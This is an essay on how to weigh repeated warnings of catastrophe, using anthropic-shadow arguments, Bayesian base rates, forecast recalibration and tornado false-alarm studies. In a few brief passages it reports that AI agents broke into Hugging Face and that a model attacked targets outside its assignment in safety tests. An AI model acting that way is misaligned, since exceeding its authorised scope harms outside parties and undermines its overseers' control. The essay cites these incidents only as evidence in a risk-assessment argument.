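As the dose rises, the patient has more reason to think the drug is harmless, but the next step becomes slightly more dangerous. So the patient was right to worry less about the drug in general, but the doctor was also right that taking 500 mg without harm didn't show that 600 mg was safe.

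Alexander applies the example to AI. Critics of a proposed AI safety law complained that people had worried about models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations and then 10²⁴, had been wrong both times, and were now worrying about 10²⁵. He thinks the people who worried are in the doctor's position, because it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view on hacking. But a system that can break into a company may be far from able to end civilisation, and some sceptics doubt that any AI could. The columns in which the drug may be harmless are a fairer comparison for that larger danger.

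Not every repeated warning fits this pattern. Alexander imagines a woman who says before each election that a Republican victory will end democracy. Republicans win, elections continue, and she says it again. The danger doesn't automatically grow from one election to the next, so he would start with a fixed chance per term and change it only when new evidence appears. A few trials without a catastrophe can also leave such an estimate almost unchanged. If someone thinks it equally likely that each new shipment of weapons to Ukraine carries a 2% risk of a Russian nuclear strike or no risk at all, three shipments without a strike should lower the probability they give to the 2% estimate only from 50% to 48.5%.

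We can tell which pattern fits a technology by looking at what changes between one trial and the next. An airline that flies the same aircraft every day is repeating a trial, so each safe landing is evidence about the next flight. A company that trains a more capable AI model every few months is raising the dose. Leaded petrol was also a rising dose, because lead built up in people's bodies.

Repeating a step that seemed safe also helps. If a patient who tolerated 500 mg takes it again and nearly dies, chance matters as well as the dose. Smaller harms that get worse as a technology becomes more powerful also suggest that the danger is rising. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment much more often than an earlier model did. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that each new release carries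 the same risk as the last.

Sometimes the record includes natural events more extreme than those a new technology would produce. In the 1980s physicists considered whether particle colliders might trigger a collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy the Earth and everything else in its path. Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered that cosmic rays collide with the Earth and the Moon at much higher energies than any accelerator would reach in the near future. They concluded that physicists could safely run colliders, since the Earth and the Moon had survived these collisions for about 4.5 billion years.

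### Why nobody records an extinction

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that our survival does not show that planet-destroying disasters are rare. If the vacuum had collapsed, nobody would be here to notice, so everyone who looks back finds a planet that survived, however common such disasters are. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could live to observe, and argue that it makes people underestimate the danger.

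Their main example is a supervolcano. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an enormous eruption in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of a thousand such planets, about 500 have no eruption, and people survive an eruption on another 50. Survivors could study the geological record on these 550 planets, but they would find an eruption on only 50, or one in eleven. The true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

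This gap grows as the eruptions get deadlier. If an event would certainly kill everyone, survivors will never find one in their past, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history. They apply this mainly to natural hazards such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* extends it to warnings in general, arguing that we can catch a doomsday preacher in a mistake only if the world survives, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job."

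In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues against this reasoning, which would make the table of fifty technologies worthless as evidence about extinction. The factor of 5.5 comes from assuming that the chance of an eruption is 50% and asking what survivors would find. Geologists need to do the reverse and infer that chance from what they find.

If the example also includes a thousand safer planets, where the chance of an eruption is only 10%, about 900 of these have no eruption, and people survive on 10 of the 100 that do. Survivors who find an eruption in their past could be on any of 50 dangerous planets or 10 safer ones, so the odds are five to one that theirs is dangerous. An astronomer on Mars who could also see the dead planets would count 500 eruptions against 100 and get the same odds. Extinction removes nine-tenths of the planets with eruptions from each group, so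 it doesn't change the comparison. People who find no eruption in their past also agree with the astronomer, at 900 to 500 in favour of the safer kind.

Thomas describes two effects that cancel. Given that people survived, the record probably contains fewer eruptions than we would expect from the true rate. But survival is more likely if eruptions are rare, so it is also evidence for a low rate. Someone who corrects only for the first effect will overestimate the danger. Even if every eruption is fatal, a long history without one suggests that eruptions are rare, just as a thousand tails in a row suggest that a coin hardly ever lands heads.

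Defenders of the anthropic shadow may reply that the Martian could have found the Earth dead, while we couldn't have. Thomas answers that conclusions should depend on the evidence people have, not on what else they might have found. He compares the argument to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Catching only large fish with such a net normally shows nothing about small ones. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, our existence is evidence about the dangers that could have prevented it.

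Toby Crisford had reached a similar conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), using a version of Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive, then have to play again with either gun. It is better to keep the same gun, because your survival is evidence that you picked the safer one, even though you could not have observed your own death. A player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for a player who always switches.

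Crisford found one way to get an anthropic shadow, but it requires two assumptions. The first is that there are so many inhabited planets that some people are sure to be alive at our stage of history, whatever the rate of disaster. The second is that each person should reason as if she had been picked at random from only the people living at that stage. He thinks that choice of group is arbitrary, and a wider group gives different results. Thomas acknowledges that his own answer depends on a disputed assumption about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. The shadow therefore can't be ruled out entirely, but defending it requires an assumption that the original argument did not state.

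Like Thomas and Crisford, *Anthropically Blind* criticizes the reasoning. It calls it reflectively inconsistent, which roughly means that people who planned their bets in advance wouldn't choose to reason this way afterwards. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* still uses the argument and extends it into the future, predicting that a bioterrorist attack or a war over Taiwan will set AI back by years or decades before it can cause extinction. On Thomas's account, past survival is no reason to expect such a setback.

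The practical difference is often small. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the shadow in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) by using the age of the Earth. If planet-destroying events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded that such events happen on average no more than once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets one in 4.5 billion years from survival alone, less than a twofold difference. Even Alexey Turchin, who defends the shadow, thinks its effect on how long the Earth will remain habitable is not very large.

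### Two hundred thousand years and eighty years

If survival does count as evidence, the length of the record matters. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates a limit on the risk from natural disasters using the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural disasters caused extinction at a constant rate μ, the chance of surviving t years would be e^(−μt). At an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is probably lower. The paper concludes that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

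They also tested whether observation selection could distort the result if intelligent life takes a long time to develop. In their simplest model, correcting for it less than doubled the upper bound. They found that the record became useless only if people needed a fixed and very long time before being able to study their own past, and they thought this implausible. Thomas argues that no correction is necessary even in that case.

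This long record covers only dangers that our ancestors faced, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress. Stone Age people survived volcanoes and asteroids, but their survival is not evidence about the risk from nuclear war or engineered diseases. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for about eighty years. If each year is a trial with the same risk, that record is compatible with a risk of nearly 4% a year by the rule of three, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of about 1.2%. By Laplace's rule, at least one use of nuclear weapons in the next hundred years is also slightly more likely than not. We shouldn't take that forecast too seriously, because the rule's starting assumption is a high risk, but eighty years without nuclear use are too few to exclude it.

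*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues against the common claim that surviving the Cold War is evidence of nothing because nobody would be here if the bombs had fallen. The roulette example shows why the claim is wrong. Getting through the Cold War is some evidence that the risk was lower than the most frightened people believed, but the evidence is weak, because a risk of 1% a year would leave a 45% chance of eighty years without a nuclear war.

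### Smaller disasters and near misses

People survive regional disasters and can record them, so counting these disasters largely avoids the dispute about the anthropic shadow. Suppose a technology causes, on average, ten regional disasters for every one that ends civilisation, and the two kinds occur independently. If civilisation-ending disasters happened once a century on average, we would expect about ten regional disasters in a hundred years. The chance of seeing none would be about 0.005%, even on planets where people survived. A century without regional disasters would therefore be strong evidence that civilisation-ending disasters are rarer than once a century.

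The weak point is the ratio of ten to one, because nobody knows the real ratio for most technologies. Scientists can count small asteroid craters and compare them with those on other planets and moons, but Ćirković and colleagues say it is unclear even then where to start extrapolating to the large ones. A technology's small accidents may also have different causes from its worst possible disaster. Car crashes, for example, are common, but even a very large number of them would not end civilisation.

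Near misses are more direct evidence of the danger. Ćirković and colleagues suggest the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago as a natural example, since it may conceivably have reduced humanity to about a thousand people. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* observes that scientists know of few such near misses, if any. If asteroids and volcanoes had often threatened to kill everyone, our ancestors should have had more of them.

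People can interpret the same near misses in opposite ways. If ten international crises in eighty years all ended without nuclear war, a pessimist could say that the world nearly ended ten times, and an optimist could say that the safeguards worked ten times. If each crisis had a 30% chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would be only about 3%, so the crises were probably less dangerous than that. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would be about 60%, which fits the record well. Together, the crises and their peaceful endings rule out both the idea that war was never possible and the idea that each crisis was almost bound to end in war.

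A count like this can include the AI incidents of 2026 if someone decides beforehand what qualifies. Otherwise worried people will include every misbehaving chatbot, and sceptics will leave out anything that did no lasting damage. Whoever counts them should also compare the number of incidents with the number of AI agents in use, since more use will produce more incidents even if the agents become safer. The count will include only what people detect and report. Hugging Face made the July attack public before OpenAI knew that its agents were probably responsible. If the agents had harmed nobody outside OpenAI, there would have been no victim to report it.

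## How large a discount the evidence supports

Discounting a warning means lowering the warner's probability, which is hard when the warner hasn't given one. A listener can instead estimate the risk from how often technologies turn out to be dangerous, then ask how much the warning should raise that estimate.

### From a warning to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a technology is dangerous are the probability that it is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe. The rule is

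odds after the warning = odds before the warning × (chance of a warning if dangerous / chance of a warning if safe).

Suppose that 1% of new technologies are dangerous, and that people warn about 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 technologies, people would warn about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 297 of the 990 safe ones. Only 9 of the 306 warnings would be right, so a warning would raise the probability that a technology is dangerous from 1% to about 3%.

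In this example 97% of warnings are false alarms, yet each one should triple the listener's estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous. Warnings would be worthless only if people warned about safe and dangerous technologies at the same rate. The absence of a warning is also informative, because only one of the 694 technologies that nobody warned about is dangerous. A technology with a warning is therefore about twenty times as likely to be dangerous as one without.

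The 90% and 30% are invented, and the catalogues of past alarms can't supply real figures because they list only warnings. To find out how often people warn about safe technologies, we would need a list of technologies that includes the ones nobody worried about.

Hrudey and Leiss (2003), in *Risk management and precaution*, show that even a very accurate test can give mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. They imagine an airport scanner that detects 99.5% of weapons and wrongly flags 2% of unarmed passengers. If one passenger in 10,000 is armed, the scanner will stop about 200 unarmed people for each armed one, so an alarm has a 0.5% chance of being right. Cutting the false alarms tenfold would make each alarm almost ten times as likely to be right, whereas detecting every weapon would barely change that chance.

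Airport staff shouldn't ignore the alarm just because it is probably false, since they can search the passenger's bag. Hrudey and Leiss recommend a second test before any drastic measure. If additional scanners were as accurate as the first and made their mistakes independently, a passenger who set off two scanners would have about a 20% chance of being armed, and one who set off three would have a 92% chance.

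A warning about a technology can be checked with a second study by different people using different methods. Ten newspaper reports that repeat one engineer's memo count as one warning. *A precautionary public health protection strategy* applies this reasoning to the suspicion that magnetic fields from power lines cause childhood leukaemia. It compares the early studies to screening tests, where most positive results are false, and recommends research on especially susceptible children and experiments on how the fields could cause the disease.

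Hrudey and Leiss add that the method fails when people have misunderstood the problem entirely, which they think is likely for an event that has never happened. For example, a metal detector's error rates are no help if the passenger is carrying plastic explosives.

### Where the starting figure comes from

The 3% also depends on the 1% we started with, which depends on the reference class. If we treat a new warning as one more of Mazur's 31 health controversies, it has a 58% chance of being valid. If we treat it as one more of Green and Armstrong's 26 alarms, none of which they scored as accurate, Laplace's rule gives it about a 4% chance.

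Those lists contain only technologies that someone had warned about, so their rates already include the effect of a warning. A listener who starts from one of those rates and then triples the odds because of a warning counts the warning twice. The same applies to a rate based on the fifty feared technologies that didn't end civilisation.

Most events belong to many classes, each with its own base rate. In 2015, people wondered whether Greece would become the first country to leave the euro. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who suggested treating a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method can work in politics but reject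 it for human extinction caused by AI. People have proposed comparing such an extinction with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that kill many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Even a good reference class can go out of date. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a guide to combining several people's forecasts, recommends using a historical rate to adjust them only if that rate has stayed fairly constant. The rate of technological disasters could easily rise as technologies become more powerful, or fall as engineers get better at safety.

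A listener who can't choose between two reference classes can average their risk estimates, but the higher estimate will largely determine the result. If one class suggests a 10% risk and the other 0.1%, and both seem equally suitable, the average is about 5%. To reach a low estimate, the listener needs a good reason to think the more dangerous class is the wrong comparison.

### Different sources need different corrections

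A uniform discount also doesn't account for who gives the warning. Suppose the warnings in the first example came from careful and careless sources, and no technology drew warnings from both.

| Source | Warns about dangerous technologies | Warns about safe technologies | Probability of danger after its warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| Careless | 30% | 25% | 1.2% |
| Both kinds together | 90% | 30% | 3% |

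Someone who treats all warnings alike will estimate 3% each time, which is much too low for the careful source and too high for the careless one. Mazur found that warnings from normal research at recognised institutions proved valid more often, which could help distinguish careful sources from careless ones, although his sample was small.

A source's motives affect how often it would warn about something safe. A carmaker loses money by recalling its own cars, so it probably wouldn't do so without a reason, whereas a rival could gain by calling the same cars dangerous even if they were safe. *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* (Saracci, 2017) lists conflicts of interest and researchers' prior beliefs among the factors that can distort a judgment that something is hazardous. Listeners should consider the same factors when a source offers reassurance.

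### Correcting a stated probability

If a warner gives a number and has made many other forecasts, a listener can calculate a correction from how those turned out. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, use a formula in which x is the stated probability and c is the corrected one:

log(c / (1 − c)) = γ × log(x / (1 − x)) + log δ.

The number δ multiplies the odds, so a value below 1 lowers every forecast. The number γ moves forecasts away from 50% if it is above 1 and towards 50% if it is below 1. If both equal 1, the forecasts need no correction. Statisticians choose the pair of values that would have made the observed outcomes most probable.

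Suppose a forecaster has made a hundred forecasts, all between 20% and 80%, and the events she called 50% likely happened only 20% of the time. She should have given those events odds of one to four instead of even odds, so δ is 0.25. But a hundred forecasts don't determine γ very precisely, and values of 0.7, 1 and 1.3 might all fit her record reasonably well. The table shows how each value would change her next forecast.

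| Stated probability | Corrected, γ = 0.7 | Corrected, γ = 1 | Corrected, γ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.025% | 0.003% |

The three corrections give similar results for a stated 20%, which is within the range of her record. For a stated 0.1%, their results differ by a factor of about sixty, and one is higher than her original estimate. So even when a forecaster's record shows that she overestimates the probability of ordinary events, we may not know whether she does the same for very rare ones.

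The correction also leaves her forecasts in the same order. Guthrie and Franck explain that such a correction can't improve how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Discounting every warning by the same rule may make the average more accurate, but it won't help anyone tell real dangers from false alarms.

The amount of data needed is manageable for ordinary events. *BRcal* (2024), which describes software for the method, reports that the test of whether a forecaster is calibrated gives sensible results with as few as 30 forecasts. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) reports that confidence that the corrected forecasts are better grows with the square root of the number of past forecasts, so doubling that confidence takes four times as many forecasts.

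The method fails for events that have never occurred. If the record contains no disasters, the fit keeps improving as δ approaches zero, and the corrected probability of every future disaster approaches zero too. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) develops ways to check forecasts of extreme events, but notes that methods for correcting them do not yet exist. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* proposes a way to correct a group's forecast on a single question by estimating the probability its members all started from. This requires no record of past outcomes, but the shared starting point can itself be wrong.

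Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's tendency to overestimate rare dangers can't be detected, even from a long record. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show from the forecasters' overall scores that the first is better, even with the more sensitive of two common scoring rules.

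That conclusion is too strong, because an overall score mixes the few relevant forecasts with many others. Suppose the events to which the second forecaster gave 1% really have a one-in-a-million chance. If we score only those forecasts, then by the rule of three, 300 of them with no event would be good evidence that 1% was too high. Someone forecasting equipment failures could build up that record. But nobody can test forecasts of human extinction on 300 independent cases, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the case that interests them.

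No one has measured how much people overestimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, so no evidence supports a specific discount, such as twofold or tenfold. A listener can still have reasons to lower the estimate in a warning, but those reasons have to come from the details of the case.

### How a discount can make an estimate worse

Suppose a toxicologist calculates a 9% chance that a food additive is harmful. She knows that her past estimates were about three times too high, so she publishes 3%. A listener who has heard about her past overestimates divides by three again and gets 1%. He should have based his correction on how accurate her published figures have been, since those include any correction she has made herself. If they have been accurate, he should accept the 3%.

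People can easily discount a forecast about AI more than once for the same reason. Scott Alexander's estimate of 20–25% for the risk of extinction already takes account of superforecasters' much lower estimates, so a reader who lowers it because superforecasters disagree counts their opinion twice. A listener can also halve an estimate once because frightening scenarios come easily to mind, again because reporters choose the most worried expert, and again because the expert gains from attention. This cuts the estimate to an eighth, although the three explanations may account for the same excess.

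A discount for the warner's bias is also a mistake when the listener can examine the evidence directly. If an engineer warns that a dam is cracked, her reliability matters to someone who has only heard the warning. But suppose the listener measures the crack, and cracks of that size are fifty times as common in dams that fail as in dams that hold. Starting from a 1% risk, the odds of failure become 50 to 99, or about a 34% chance, even if the engineer has a history of false alarms.

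Her bias could still affect what she chose to show him. If she inspected a hundred dams and took him to the worst, he needs to know about the other 99 before he draws conclusions about dams in general. Many listeners also can't judge technical evidence and have to rely on the source. A reader doesn't need to discount the fact that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the victim and outside investigators have confirmed it. But a warner's claim that the attack makes extinction more likely is an interpretation, so her judgment matters.

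People who know about a bias may also correct for it too much. Wilson and Brekke (1994), quoted in Econlib (2010), reviewed studies of how people correct for bias. Telling people that something might bias them removed the effect in some studies and made no difference in others, and in still others they corrected too little or too much. For example, people who have just been thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. When they realised that something arbitrary had made them think of kindness, they often rated the stranger as less kind than normal.

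Meyers-Levy and Tybout (1997) similarly proposed that a new product's surroundings affect shoppers' impressions of it, and that shoppers who think this influence is inappropriate try to remove it and overcorrect. These experiments show that people can know about a bias without knowing how large it is. None of them concerned estimates of catastrophe, and they don't show that people who discount warnings usually go too far.

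### The chance that the argument is wrong

There is a better reason to lower a high estimate, which is that the argument behind it may contain a mistake. The same reasoning raises very low estimates, and that was the case that interested Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

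P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the risk of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

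Mistakes are probably more common than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Nuclear physicists expected the 1954 American bomb test Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

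Their main case is the particle collider. Physicists had used an argument with about thirty steps to calculate that the risk of one collider turning the Earth into "strange matter" was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the risk the physicists had calculated. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a later collider would create a dangerous black hole.

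A safety case is more reliable when it rests on several independent arguments. The case for the later collider used three. The first was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that any that didn't evaporate would have to shed their electric charge quickly to be dangerous when made by a collider but harmless when made by cosmic rays, and current physics suggests they couldn't. The third was that black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that all three failed would be one in a million.

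For a warning, the formula works in the other direction. Suppose someone argues that there is a 90% chance of disaster. A listener who thinks the argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, and that the risk is 1% if it is flawed, should put the risk at about 45%. Very confident warnings therefore deserve a substantial discount. But to cut a 10% estimate to 1% for this reason, the listener must think there is at least a 90% chance that the argument is flawed, which someone who hasn't studied it can seldom justify. If the 10% estimate already allowed for possible mistakes, even a smaller cut might count them twice.

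The formula's weak point is its estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this number is for colliders, but think it would be bold to put it below 0.15% without a substantial argument. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to a similar habit among writers who defend claims about the distant future by saying that they surely deserve at least a 1% probability. Thorstad replies that anyone can invent alarming possibilities, such as a dictator named Carol who tortures every living being for a very long time. Most of these must be extremely improbable, because many of them exclude one another and their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

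The philosopher Richard Chappell answered that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default. He added that a house fire is unlikely but still worth insuring against. Both have a point. Thorstad shows that describing a frightening scenario isn't enough to justify giving it a 1% probability, but his dictator scenario has no mechanism or evidence to support it. There is a better case for assigning a higher probability when a warning includes a mechanism, though the listener still has to judge how much higher.

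### Whether governments should use such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should set these probabilities aside. They argue that a government must justify restrictions to the people who lose by them, and that an estimate based on neither a reference class nor a tested theory is a guess. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it. They would support only policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

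Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus and cites its forecasts of Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Its users put the chance at 34% in mid-December and 70% by 11 February, while *Foreign Policy* and Al Jazeera published articles saying an invasion was unlikely or wouldn't happen. This is a single success, chosen afterwards, on a political question with a short deadline. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for such questions.

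Hickman makes a better case with an invented sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 by itself. The sceptic's present estimate should therefore be at least ten times higher. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it supports her argument, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if the sceptic had only called the risk negligible.

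*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that officials often have to use rough and disputed probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large trials to draw on either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about a risk is also a choice. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that if the forecasts are so unreliable, the two can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase the risk. The commenter also asks why policies must be helpful if the risk is negligible but needn't be helpful if it is high.

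Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an expensive policy shouldn't be based on the median forecast alone. But unreliable forecasts are no reason to assume that the risk is close to zero, and for many decisions a rough range for the risk is enough.

### What a tenfold discount changes

Suppose someone warns of a 10% chance of a disaster that would cause £100 billion of damage, and a listener cuts the probability to 1%. One precaution would prevent the disaster for £100 million, a thousandth of the loss, so by the action threshold it is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.1%. Another would prevent it for £2 billion, a fiftieth of the loss, and is worthwhile if the probability is above 2%. The table adds a third precaution that costs £20 billion.

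| Cost of the precaution | Action threshold | At the stated 10% | At the discounted 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 0.1% | Worth taking | Worth taking |
| £2 billion | 2% | Worth taking | Not worth taking |
| £20 billion | 20% | Not worth taking | Not worth taking |

The discount changes the decision only for the £2 billion precaution. To reject the cheapest precaution, the listener would have to cut the warner's estimate more than a hundredfold. People already accept in daily life that a small risk can justify an inexpensive precaution. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who point out that cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet.

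The size of the discount can determine whether the government pays for the £2 billion precaution. If the true probability is 1% and the government accepts the warner's estimate of 10%, it spends £2 billion to avoid an average loss of £1 billion. If the true probability is 3% and the government cuts the estimate to 1%, it saves £2 billion but takes on an average loss of £3 billion. Either mistake costs £1 billion on average, so neither believing the warner nor discounting her estimate is automatically the cautious choice.

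The government may also be able to find out more before it decides. At a 1% risk, doing nothing costs £1 billion on average. If a study could show for certain whether the danger was real, the government would spend the £2 billion only if it was, which would cost £20 million on average. The study would therefore be worth up to £980 million, provided it finished in time.

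## What happens when listeners discount warnings

A listener who divides every risk estimate in a warning by ten may refuse a precaution that was worth taking. People who give warnings also notice when they are ignored, and may respond by warning more forcefully or less often. Listeners change too as they experience false alarms. Most of the evidence about listeners comes from weather warnings, which are frequent enough for researchers to compare places with many false alarms to places with few.

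### Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf effect

Forecasters have long worried that people who hear too many false alarms will stop taking shelter, and they often cite the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. Brenda Mackie's briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* adds, citing Breznitz, that people who act on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it. American tornado warnings are a good test because in about three-quarters of them, no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

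If false alarms make people complacent, tornadoes should kill and injure more people where false alarms are common. The economists Simmons and Sutter tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), using American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared casualties with the local false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%, other things being equal. They didn't observe whether anyone took shelter, so ignored warnings are only one possible explanation.

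For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone within a few weeks of 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything in response, and in particular less likely to have taken shelter. Yet they didn't seem to know their county's ratio. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 65% of respondents rated local false alarms at 1 or 2, although most of the areas had ratios above 50%.

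A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto 2019), found no such effect in four online surveys of about 4,100 residents of the southeastern United States in 2016. Residents guessed on average that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, but the actual rate in their counties averaged about 87%. The actual rate did not predict whether residents said they had acted on a warning. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, the reverse of the cry-wolf effect.

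These results differ by more than random error would usually explain. Trainor and colleagues estimate that the odds of a resident acting on a warning are about 55% lower in a county with a 90% false alarm ratio than in one with a 50% ratio. Lim and colleagues estimate that the odds are slightly higher in the 90% county, and their margins of error make a drop of more than about a quarter unlikely.

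Each study has a weakness that could explain the difference. Trainor and colleagues asked about events that people could still remember clearly, but the study covered only 17 events, so some other difference between a few counties could have produced the result. Only 11% of the households they tried to survey took part. Lim and colleagues had far more respondents from more places, but relied on respondents' memories of past tornadoes. They also asked people how a false alarm would affect them, and 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning. Respondents may have known this was the responsible answer.

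Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect. False alarms probably make some people slower to act on tornado warnings, but nobody has shown that the effect is large or universal. According to Mackie, people who understand why a false alarm occurred usually respond just as well to the next warning.

### Icy roads in the laboratory

An experiment can change the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 simulated nights, the student could salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing (LeClerc, 2014, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*). So salting was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was above 20%.

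A computer program advised most of the students whether to salt. For some, it recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 10%. For others, the threshold was 20%, 30% or 40%. A compliance score of 1 means that students who saw the advice made the recommended choice no more often than students who never saw it.

| Chance at which the program advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights without a warning | Compliance score |
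|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 1.00 |

Students ignored the program in the last row, which gave the fewest false alarms but failed to warn them of 11 of the 18 freezing nights, so compliance did not depend only on false alarms. They were right to ignore it, since it told them not to salt when the chance of freezing was 35%. Someone who becomes more reluctant to warn can therefore lose listeners too. Lim and colleagues describe a field study in which Ripberger and colleagues similarly found that missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service.

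People may also believe a warning and still do nothing. *Sources of Bias in Naturalistic Decision Making Under Risk* (Qin, 2024) describes simulated tornado tasks in which players lost 90 points if they sheltered and 1,000 if a tornado hit them unsheltered, so they should have sheltered whenever the chance of a tornado was above 9%. Players slightly overestimated that chance but still sheltered too seldom. Qin's own experiments suggest that people wait to act until the probability is somewhere between the correct threshold and 50%. A town's failure to respond to a siren therefore doesn't show that its residents discounted the warning, and a forecaster who inflates the probability to overcome disbelief may be addressing the wrong problem.

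### From tornadoes to technologies

Tornado warnings come from one public agency and concern the next hour or so. The residents Lim and colleagues surveyed lived in counties that had received about 12 or 13 warnings in five years, and obeying one usually meant spending some time in a basement or bathroom. A warning about a new technology may come from a scientist, a campaigner or a rival company. It can take decades to prove right or wrong, and obeying it may cost billions.

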